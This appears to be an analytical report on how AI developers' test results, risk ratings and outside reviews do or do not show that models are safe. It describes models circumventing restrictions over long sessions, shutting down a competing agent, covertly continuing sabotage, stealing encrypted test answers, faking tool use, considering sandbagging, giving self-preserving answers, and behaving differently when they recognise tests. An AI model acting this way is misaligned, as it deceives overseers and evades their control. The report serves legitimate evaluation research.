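
Good scores would mean little if Anthropic had trained the model to pass those particular tests. Anthropic considered this risk low. It said it did not train directly against its audits or monitors, and built no copies of its alignment tests for use in training. It also filtered out public test sets using marker strings, which let a developer recognise and remove a document.

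When an audit or real use reveals a problem, Anthropic first looks for the cause. It then builds a small test that reproduces the problem, tries remedies against that test, and trains on different data. It keeps the broader audits and monitoring out of this loop so that they can still serve as an independent check.

Staff had seen Mythos Preview's worst behaviour in early internal use. They added training tasks that penalised destructive workarounds and attempts to gain extra permissions. They designed these tasks to differ from the tests, did not adjust them in response to test scores, and did not try to imitate the real settings where the problems had arisen. Any later improvement in those settings would therefore have to come from a more general change in behaviour. The tasks also gave no reward for finishing the job, since such a reward might have taught the model to misbehave more discreetly.

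This is a fairly good argument, because it rests on practices that an auditor could check against training records. But Anthropic acts on what its audits find, so the audits influence training indirectly. Anthropic also pointed out a bias in the audit. Some scenarios continued real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had behaved badly, so a new model that behaved just as badly in other situations would look safer than it was. Anthropic did not think this had much effect on its results.

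A sound answer on overfitting would not settle how much risk a model poses. Anthropic expected to rate a much more capable model with similar tendencies as higher risk. An overseer could then see the same failure rates in two successive reports but a worse overall risk rating in the second.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rates several catastrophic risks separately. The rating in the April report covers the risk that a model acting on its own inside a powerful organisation will tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes later disasters more likely. This rating rose in two steps during 2026.

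| Report | Most capable models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

An overseer who saw only the words "very low" would have noticed no change between February and April.

Press accounts of the August increase emphasise different causes. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes it to recent cybersecurity incidents, including cyberattacks that three Anthropic models carried out during internal tests. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* gives more weight to behaviour in controlled experiments, including one in which Mythos 5 shut down an agent that was competing with it for resources.

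The August report also covered a failure in Anthropic's filters rather than in a model's behaviour. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate answers from the company's models, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). About 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations passed through these platforms. Anthropic searched the conversations afterwards and found no clear malicious use, but concluded that other, unknown problems were now more likely.

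The danger already existed when Anthropic published its February report, which did not treat these platforms as a source of risk. Repairing the filters then lowered the risk on the platforms, but the estimate of risk rose because the discovery gave Anthropic a reason to worry more about its other safeguards.

A simple calculation shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose an overseer thinks there is an 80% chance that a company averages one serious incident a year and a 20% chance that it averages four, which gives an estimate of 1.6 a year. Three incidents then occur in six months. If incidents happen independently, the probability of the higher rate rises to about 78%, and the estimate to 3.3 a year. The estimate has roughly doubled, even though the company may be as dangerous as it was before.

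In Anthropic's case, both the risk and the knowledge of it probably changed. According to SC Media, the company was making heavy internal use of a more capable model. That would raise exposure and severity. The incidents also revealed weaknesses that may have existed for some time. In its August report, Anthropic made separate arguments about known and unknown forms of misalignment, and listed as a limitation that its models might be better at covert action than it believed.

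Outsiders have had little chance to tell the two causes apart. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based only on Anthropic's internal report.

February's "very low" rating may have been correct if new models brought all the extra risk. But if the incidents revealed a risk that already existed, that rating was too optimistic, and an overseer should suspect that "low" is too optimistic as well. A developer can help by rating its old models again using what it has since learned.

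### What a clean test result proves

The most serious failures are often too rare to appear in testing. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The new agent in the example does 2 million tasks a month, so this result is compatible with 2,000 failures a month, ten times as many as the agent actually has. The company would need about 30,000 clean tests to support its rate of 1 in 10,000. The true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that.

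The limit also depends on several assumptions, including that the tests are independent. Many test sets, however, contain rewordings of a few basic prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an approximate correction. If each basic prompt has 25 versions and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, then 3,000 prompts are equivalent to only about 880 independent ones, and the limit for the agent rises from 2,000 failures a month to about 6,800. Similarly, when an expert adapts each prompt to the last answer, a hundred prompts together count as one trial.

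The scorer must also detect failures. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles. A company that fixes each failure and repeats the same tests until none remain cannot use the formula, because it kept testing until it got a clean result. The tests must also resemble real use, and the model must behave the same way in use as it does when it detects a test. Without some reason to believe both, a clean result puts no limit on failures in use.

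Kaur's main question is how far a clean result should change an overseer's mind. Suppose the overseer is unsure whether a model's failure rate is p or half of p. Each clean test multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2), which is very close to 1 when p is small. Let N be the largest number of tests the developer can afford, and τ the factor by which the overseer wants the odds to shrink. The boundary is then approximately:

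p = −2 ln(τ) / N

Kaur proves that a developer can afford enough clean tests above this failure rate but not below it, however varied the prompts. If the developer can afford 100,000 tests and the overseer only wants the odds to halve, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000.

AdvBench, a widely used test of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table uses Kaur's formulas for a test of that size and an overseer who initially considers the two rates equally likely.

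| Rates the overseer is comparing | Probability of the higher rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |

In the top row, a clean result is strong evidence. Even a single failure is reassuring, because a rate of 1 in 100 would usually produce about five. In the bottom row, a clean result has almost no effect, while one failure is quite informative. The two results are equally informative when the higher rate is about 1 in 750. The statement "we observed no harmful responses" in a system card can therefore be good evidence about a common failure but nearly worthless as evidence about a rare one.

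Severity affects how much evidence an overseer should demand. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need 915 tests without a failure if the higher rate is 1 in 100, but about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

A better test can provide more evidence about whether a model is dangerous than a longer one. Suppose an expert attack draws harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. In the middle row of the table, the same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts. But if the attack also works on safe models 85% of the time, one failure reduces the odds by only a third. A developer who reports an attack's success rate should therefore also report its success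 rates against a model known to be dangerous and against one known to be safe.

The mathematics, which Kaur calls elementary, extends a result that statisticians published in 1983. The paper uses assumed failure rates because developers publish few real ones. It also leaves open whether adaptive attacks could find rare failures much more efficiently than the theorems allow.

### Averages and severe failures

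A severe failure found in testing can barely change the average score. In its main audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged scores out of 10 across about 2,300 investigations. If one investigation had gone from the best possible score to the worst, the average would have changed by about 0.004. Anthropic described the incidents it knew about at the start of its alignment assessment, so the average did not hide them.

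One narrow danger grew while the averages improved. An outside partner gave models a research task in which an AI had already begun to undermine the work, and checked whether they would continue the sabotage. An early Mythos Preview did so in 12% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In those cases, its written reasoning did not match its actions 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Multiplying the two rates gives apparently covert sabotage in about 7.8% of all cases, up from 0.15%. A later version continued the sabotage in 7% of cases. The partner never saw Mythos Preview start such sabotage unprompted, and it was unclear whether the model would ever meet this situation in real use.

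The severity term in the formula can hide the same kind of problem. Suppose a failure in the agent example has a severity of 41 on the high-stakes tenth of tasks and 1 on the rest, for an average of 5. The 200 monthly failures then have a total severity of 200 if they all happen on ordinary tasks and 8,200 if they all happen on high-stakes ones. The failure rate and the average severity across tasks are the same in both cases, so an overseer needs separate failure rates for ordinary and high-stakes tasks.

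Averages can also make it hard to tell what a safety ranking measures. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared two very different rankings for OpenAI. The first used WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Fifteen models from four developers each answered 10,000 prompts from it, and an OpenAI model judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. The second came from published results of Anthropic's Petri audit, which uses invented scenarios to look for high-stakes behaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight.

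Eleven models appeared in both rankings, in nearly the same order. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both. This similarity is surprising because WildChat conversations are so ordinary. About two thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the two methods agree. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well when the stakes are high, in which case ordinary conversations provide useful evidence about serious dangers. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, excessive compliance and poor judgment about what to refuse. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and neither ranking would reveal much about rare, severe failures.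 OpenAI's researchers do not know which explanation is right.

The size of the WildChat sample gives some support to the second explanation. With 10,000 prompts, a model could easily show no examples of a failure rarer than about 1 in 3,300, so common faults must have determined most of that ranking. The first explanation could still be right, because common faults might predict severe ones.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates. They also warn that their judge, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's other models. They got almost the same ranking with another judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

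Separate Petri scores for severe behaviour would help to decide between the explanations. If a ranking based only on deception and resistance to oversight still matched the ranking from ordinary chats, overseers could be more reassured by a good average. If it did not, a model could rank first overall and still be among the worst for the failures that matter most.

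## When tests do not resemble use, or the model recognises them

A clean test result is weak evidence about real use if the tests differ from the model's real work, or if the model behaves differently because it recognises the tests. The score doesn't show whether either is true.

### A model that outlasted its tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

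Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around the restriction. In some cases each step looked acceptable on its own, but together they led to a result that nobody would have approved. A safety control that judges one action at a time can miss this.

Repeated attempts alone can make a rare failure likely. Suppose each attempt to get round a restriction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. A model that stops after ten attempts gets through about 1% of the time, and one that makes a thousand attempts gets through about 63% of the time. A test that ends after ten attempts would give the same result for both.

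OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

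OpenAI deserves credit for finding the gap while few people had access, and for publishing an account of it. But the evidence that the repair worked is limited. OpenAI gives no count of sessions or failures. The replays came from known incidents, so they are weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. A replay can also look safe because the model happened not to try the same thing again, as OpenAI notes in a footnote.

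### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests resemble use more closely by basing them on real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI with a method they call deployment simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The method starts with a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model. Software removes identifying details, and the researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed, and AI graders with fixed instructions count the listed kinds. If 20 of 100,000 replies contain hateful content, the forecast for real use is 20 per 100,000. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model to check how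 far off the forecast was.

OpenAI's system cards usually report the failure rate on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that have made models misbehave before. These prompts are useful for stress testing, but Williams and colleagues' data show that failure rates on them can be a poor guide to what users encounter.

| Content and models compared | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures in use, per 100,000 replies |
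|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.8 to 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% to 5.7% | 17.8 to 39.0 |

For sexual content, the test score improved by about 40% while failures in use rose by two thirds. For extremism, the score stayed at a perfect zero while failures in use rose more than fivefold, though they remained very rare. An overseer who relied on either score to judge real use would have misjudged the direction of the risk. For violent wrongdoing, the score worsened while safety in use improved.

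Simulation did better, although it also wrongly predicted a fall in sexual content. In 13 comparisons of this kind, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while challenging prompts did so in 7. Some of these changes may have little to do with the models, because users' requests shift and OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT between releases. Failure rates often varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next.

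### The forecast for GPT-5.4

The method's hardest test was forecasting 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the method and registered new predictions on 20 April. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, but the new predictions came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

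Five of the 20 categories show how much the quality varied. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
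| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

With the simulation, OpenAI would have foreseen that false claims about tools were about to triple. It would also have expected fabricated facts to fall by half, when they rose by a fifth.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The predicted rate was 21 times too low. An overseer who compared that prediction with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it more than tripled.

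Williams and colleagues compared the simulation forecast with two simple baselines. The first estimated real rates from the challenging-prompt scores, using the past relationship between them. Simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories this baseline covered. The second assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall.

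The overall verdict depends on the scoring rule. If the forecast rate is p and graders find K failures in N conversations, the score is:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count more probable. Common failures affect the score most. The forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, but that error raised the score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did. It also slightly outweighed the gain from the good forecast about tools.

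Even the win over challenging prompts is uncertain. In the blind predictions from April, it was clearly significant by the usual statistical test (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected an error that had made the challenging-prompts baseline look worse than it was, which left the win only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). In the March predictions, the only ones made before release, the win was not significant (p = 0.13).

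An overseer could still prefer simulation to assuming that nothing will change, because that assumption can never give a warning. Simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest errors also seem fixable. Most of the big discrepancies remained when the team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own time in service, so using older conversations was not the main cause. The team suspects its software, which generated replies differently from the live product, and has since fixed this. It estimates that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the live system.

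Rare failures are harder to fix. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Long tasks are also difficult to test because an agent's work depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this second model a copy of the code from the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to networks. An AI judge then compared real and simulated continuations and picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. A judge that could not tell them apart would score 50%. Simulating agents therefore looks feasible,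 but a session that looks realistic can still give a poor forecast.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside reviewers rarely have access to private conversations. One possible substitute is WildChat, the public collection of conversations behind the comparison with Petri's rankings. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. They compared how often 19 kinds of failure occurred in these replies with how often they occurred in real use.

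For misalignment categories, such as deceiving users about completed work, estimates were off by an average factor of 3.6 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when it could not. With an error of 4.0, a true rate of 40 per 100,000 might be estimated as 10 or 160. Across all categories, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate.

The estimates' raw errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories closest to agent work than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6, because these six are among the eight misalignment categories. The two calculations probably average the errors differently, so that a few very large errors dominate one and barely affect the other. Either way, old chats are a poor guide to what an agent will do with tools.

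Williams and colleagues compared public and private data for three models. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent conversations. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reviewer could therefore use WildChat to challenge a developer who reports 1 failure in 100,000 when the public data suggest 1 in 1,000, but not to check a claim that a new model is 30% safer than the last. It is also unclear whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models, since its conversations came from ChatGPT.

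### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Tests made from real conversations have the further advantage of looking less like tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it which were evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file named solution.py.

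This experiment shows that the model can identify a test when someone asks, but not whether it considers the question while it works. To find that out, researchers look at what the model writes and at its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

The simpler measure is stated awareness, for which an AI judge reads the model's reasoning and replies and counts remarks that the situation may be a test. In one invented scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that "this is likely an alignment/evaluation scenario".

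To detect test awareness that a model does not state, researchers give it pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they describe a test. They subtract the activations for one set of prompts from those for the other, which gives a direction inside the model. Activations far along that direction in a new conversation suggest that the model is treating the conversation as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses probes of this kind on six open-weight models, along with an AI judge to detect stated awareness. Anthropic also has a tool that turns activations into short written descriptions.

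In one of Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos Preview, a simulated bank customer hinted at suicide. The model gently offered details of a crisis line, and its written reasoning treated the customer as a real person in distress. But verbal descriptions of its internal activations included "This is an AI safety test scenario". A reviewer who read only the text would have seen no sign of test awareness. The internal measures are also imperfect, because Anthropic found its probe noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbal descriptions.

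System cards from the first half of 2026 give several rates, but they count different things.

| Model and setting | What testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK government tests | Interactions that mention being evaluated | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's audit | Turns with stated or internal signs | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview, internal use | Turns with internal signs | about 0.3% |
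| Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's audit | Transcripts with stated awareness | about 6% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation less often than the two earlier models that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested, which did so in about 11% of interactions, but it was better at recognising tests. In results that Anthropic published in the system card, Opus 4.6 picked out the test from a pair of conversations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. When shown a single test, it recognised it 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. An overseer who tracked only how often the models mentioned evaluation would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 was less able to recognise tests.

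Stated awareness of being tested has since risen again. Anthropic said that Sonnet 5, released in June, expressed it significantly more often than earlier models. Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found more stated awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors, while data from Petri suggested the opposite.

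### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for alignment risk, received early versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. In preliminary tests, it saw no egregious misalignment but high levels of stated awareness of being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in a joint statement that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

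The main reason was therefore the model's awareness of being tested, and the other was the time needed to deal with it. Anthropic printed the statement in full. A shorter summary could easily have kept "no egregious misalignment" and dropped the rest, which would have made an inconclusive test look reassuring.

UK AISI had seen the model mention evaluation only rarely, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the scenario. It found no sabotage of safety research in three working days of testing, but warned that the model's evaluation awareness complicated this result. METR (2026), which reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It still recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

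### Suppressing awareness

In 2025, Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals at several points in its later training and found a dramatic increase in the model's awareness of being tested during alignment tests. Good behaviour on those tests could therefore mean that the model had become safer or that it had become better at recognising them.

Suppression experiments try to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test. Researchers take the direction in the model's activations that represents testing, subtract a small multiple of it, and run the tests again. They also repeat the procedure with unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, to check whether interference of any kind would change behaviour.

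For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried four directions, and one had a clear effect. Suppressing it led to a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the business deploying the model. Opus 4.6 then behaved worse than Opus 4.5 normally did, though still better than Sonnet 4.5. The comparison puts Opus 4.6 at a disadvantage, because Anthropic did not suppress the other models' awareness of being tested. But it shows the effect was large enough to matter when two models have similar scores.

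Tests of blackmail, framing someone for crimes and sabotaging research were more reassuring, because misbehaviour stayed close to zero throughout. But in the blackmail test, suppression almost eliminated stated awareness while internal signs of awareness remained fairly common. So the test could not show how the model behaves when it does not recognise the scenario at all.

The results were similar for an early version of Mythos Preview. Suppression moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly through cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic reported that even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it. This is fairly good evidence that at least part of the improvement from one model to the next was real.

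*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that both suppressed and increased an open model's awareness of being tested. In that model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, increasing awareness improved the score, cutting the rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7% to 39.9%. Words that signal awareness also became more common in its output, rising from 0.8% to 5.2%. Suppressing awareness barely changed the rate of self-preserving answers, probably because the model rarely showed awareness to begin with.

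### Must awareness change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it usually does. Anthropic makes this point about Sonnet 5, where it has seen only modest effects on behaviour, and made it about Opus 4.8 too. In the Mythos Preview audit, the scenarios that produced the most unstated awareness of being tested did not get obviously different alignment scores. In the self-preservation experiments, DeepSeek-R1 showed awareness in 10.1% of cases and still gave self-preserving answers 51.1% of the time.

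Suppression may also exaggerate the problem. Many misuse tests contain absurd requests, and a model may recognise malicious requests partly by suspecting that they are staged. If the same suspicion also protects it against real attackers, suppressing it disables a safeguard that would work in use. Anthropic offers this as a possible explanation of the Opus 4.6 results. One way to check is to look for the same internal signs when real users attempt misuse. The 0.3% rate for Mythos Preview does not answer this question, because it comes from ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic.

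These arguments are reasonable for everyday misuse, where researchers have many examples and can measure the effect. They are weaker for a model that would do serious damage only when confident that nobody would catch it. UK AISI listed this possibility among the limits of its tests. A small average effect does not rule it out, and neither does an experiment that leaves much of the model's awareness of being tested in place.

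### What a report can claim when awareness is high

The possible distortion depends on the share of tests that the model recognises. Call this share s. The failure rate in testing is then:

measured rate = s × (rate when aware) + (1 − s) × (rate when unaware)

In the worst case, the model never fails on tests it recognises, and its failure rate in use is the measured rate divided by (1 − s), where s is the share of tests it recognises. If all the unclear turns in the Mythos Preview audit involved awareness of being tested, s would be 17% and the failure rate in use would be at most 1.2 times the measured rate. If the model recognised 95% of the tests, the rate in use could be 20 times the measured rate. These figures assume that the detector finds every case of awareness and that recognised tests are otherwise like the rest.

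The second assumption is doubtful. Mythos Preview showed high rates of unstated awareness of being tested in scenarios about its own shutdown, and Sonnet 5 stated its awareness mostly in the most extreme scenarios. A low overall rate of awareness can therefore reassure an overseer about common failures but provides almost no evidence about severe ones. Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real sessions, which Anthropic found made its tests of Sonnet 5 more realistic. But some dangerous situations have never occurred in use, so there are no sessions to copy. UK AISI, which calls evaluation awareness a key issue in alignment testing, is also working on making tests more realistic.

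A model's awareness that it is being tested does not undermine a high score on a dangerous ability, but somebody still has to check how the model got its answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model recognised a test, broke the encryption on the answers and took them. Its score on that test would have overstated the skill the testers wanted to measure.

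A low score on a test of a dangerous ability is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back. In one biology test, a version of Sonnet 5 without safety training reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark or red-team exercise and considered giving a superficial answer, then decided against it. Anthropic found no sign of deliberate underperformance that would have affected its results. But it had earlier written of Opus 4.6 that sufficiently subtle underperformance could easily go undetected.

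Claims about how well a model behaves in use need the most care. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests for sabotage and sees none, but finds signs in 2,700 of them that the model suspected a test. The developer can report that the model committed no sabotage in the tests, but not that sabotage in use is rarer than 1 in 1,000. Only the other 300 tests are evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, and 300 tests without sabotage are compatible with a rate of 1 in 100.

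## How test results become a conclusion of low risk

Someone has to judge whether a set of test scores means "very low risk", and readers usually get the scores and the conclusion with little of the reasoning that connects them. One chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a good place to examine such reasoning, because METR reviewed the chapter in detail and published its objections.

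The chapter covers AI models that carry out research and development. Anthropic thinks such models could one day speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries or make people lose control. It rated the current risk as very low, arguing that Opus 4.6 could not yet match an entry-level researcher and so was far from automating AI research as a whole. Anthropic also used AI research, the field it understood best, as an early proxy for other fields such as energy and cyberwarfare. It reasoned that a model unable to automate AI research probably could not automate those fields either.

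Anthropic listed five kinds of evidence about the model's ability.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems from a public test | About 21 of 45 solved |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or near saturation on most tasks |
| Second internal set of research tasks | 0.613, against a "rule-out threshold" of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | No participant thought the model met the threshold |
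| Pace of improvement from model to model | Fairly steady, with low confidence |

Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 mark that Anthropic had set using the judgement of the person who designed the tests. A model that scores below 0.6 probably cannot match an entry-level researcher, but one that scores above it may or may not be able to. Anthropic could therefore no longer use the test to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job.

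Saturation had weakened other tests too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now take only months to saturate tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years. In the Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in LifeArchitect's newsletter *The Memo* (2026), Anthropic wrote that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out" the level of autonomy in question.

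### The survey of 16 staff

Most of the tests were saturated, so Anthropic based its conclusion about risk mainly on a staff survey, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

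The lowest-risk answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People would have ticked that box whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%, so even if all 16 had ticked it, that would not show that they thought the chance was very low.

Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported in the system card that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that this statement counted a missing answer as a no. It thought Anthropic should have reported that 15 people put the chance below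 50% after follow-up and that one did not directly answer.

Anthropic followed up only with five people whose answers implied higher risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, but Anthropic didn't ask them, so the follow-up could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. METR considered this a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

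The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Staff learned from its title and first sentence that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a threshold. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter well, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's reports about how AI affects their work.

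The survey did have some value. Staff gave concrete reasons for their answers, such as the model's inability to manage itself through a week-long, ambiguous task. An outsider could check that claim by giving the model such a task. The question also set a lower bar than full automation, since a model that can't replace the most junior researcher is unlikely to replace all of them.

But METR pointed out that a model could be dangerous without replacing everyone. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously. The median survey respondent estimated a productivity gain of 100%, or twice as much work done, which hints at this effect. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before other fields, instead of assuming it.

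### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. Some unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped. If METR had had only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

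An example with made-up numbers shows how both judgements can be right. Suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research. A survey like Anthropic's would give a favourable result 95% of the time if the model lacked the ability and 60% of the time if it had it. A favourable result therefore lowers the director's estimate only to 6.6%. Suppose also that months of public use without any sign of such automation would be 99% likely if the model lacked the ability and 20% likely if it had it. That evidence lowers the estimate to 1.4%, so most of the reduction comes from outside the report.

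A board that hears only that METR agreed will probably accept the same kind of survey for the next model, which may be much more capable, but if it hears only that the evidence was inadequate, it may conclude that Opus 4.6 is dangerous, which METR did not believe. Evidence from months of public use is also not available on the day a model launches, and it will never exist for a model that a company uses only internally.

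Anthropic's response dealt with the wording. By 27 April, METR expected the company to state that one respondent had never directly answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements staff had been asked to imagine. METR updated its review on that assumption and dropped two objections. The larger objections remained because "under 50%" does not mean "very unlikely", and rewording could not change that.

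For future surveys, METR recommended asking more people, wording questions neutrally, and either adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting respondents give any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to say how long respondents had used the model and to report earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in how efficiently its algorithms use computing power.

### How a scoring rule sets the headline

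METR's own tests require judgement too. One of its best-known measures is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person rather than the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

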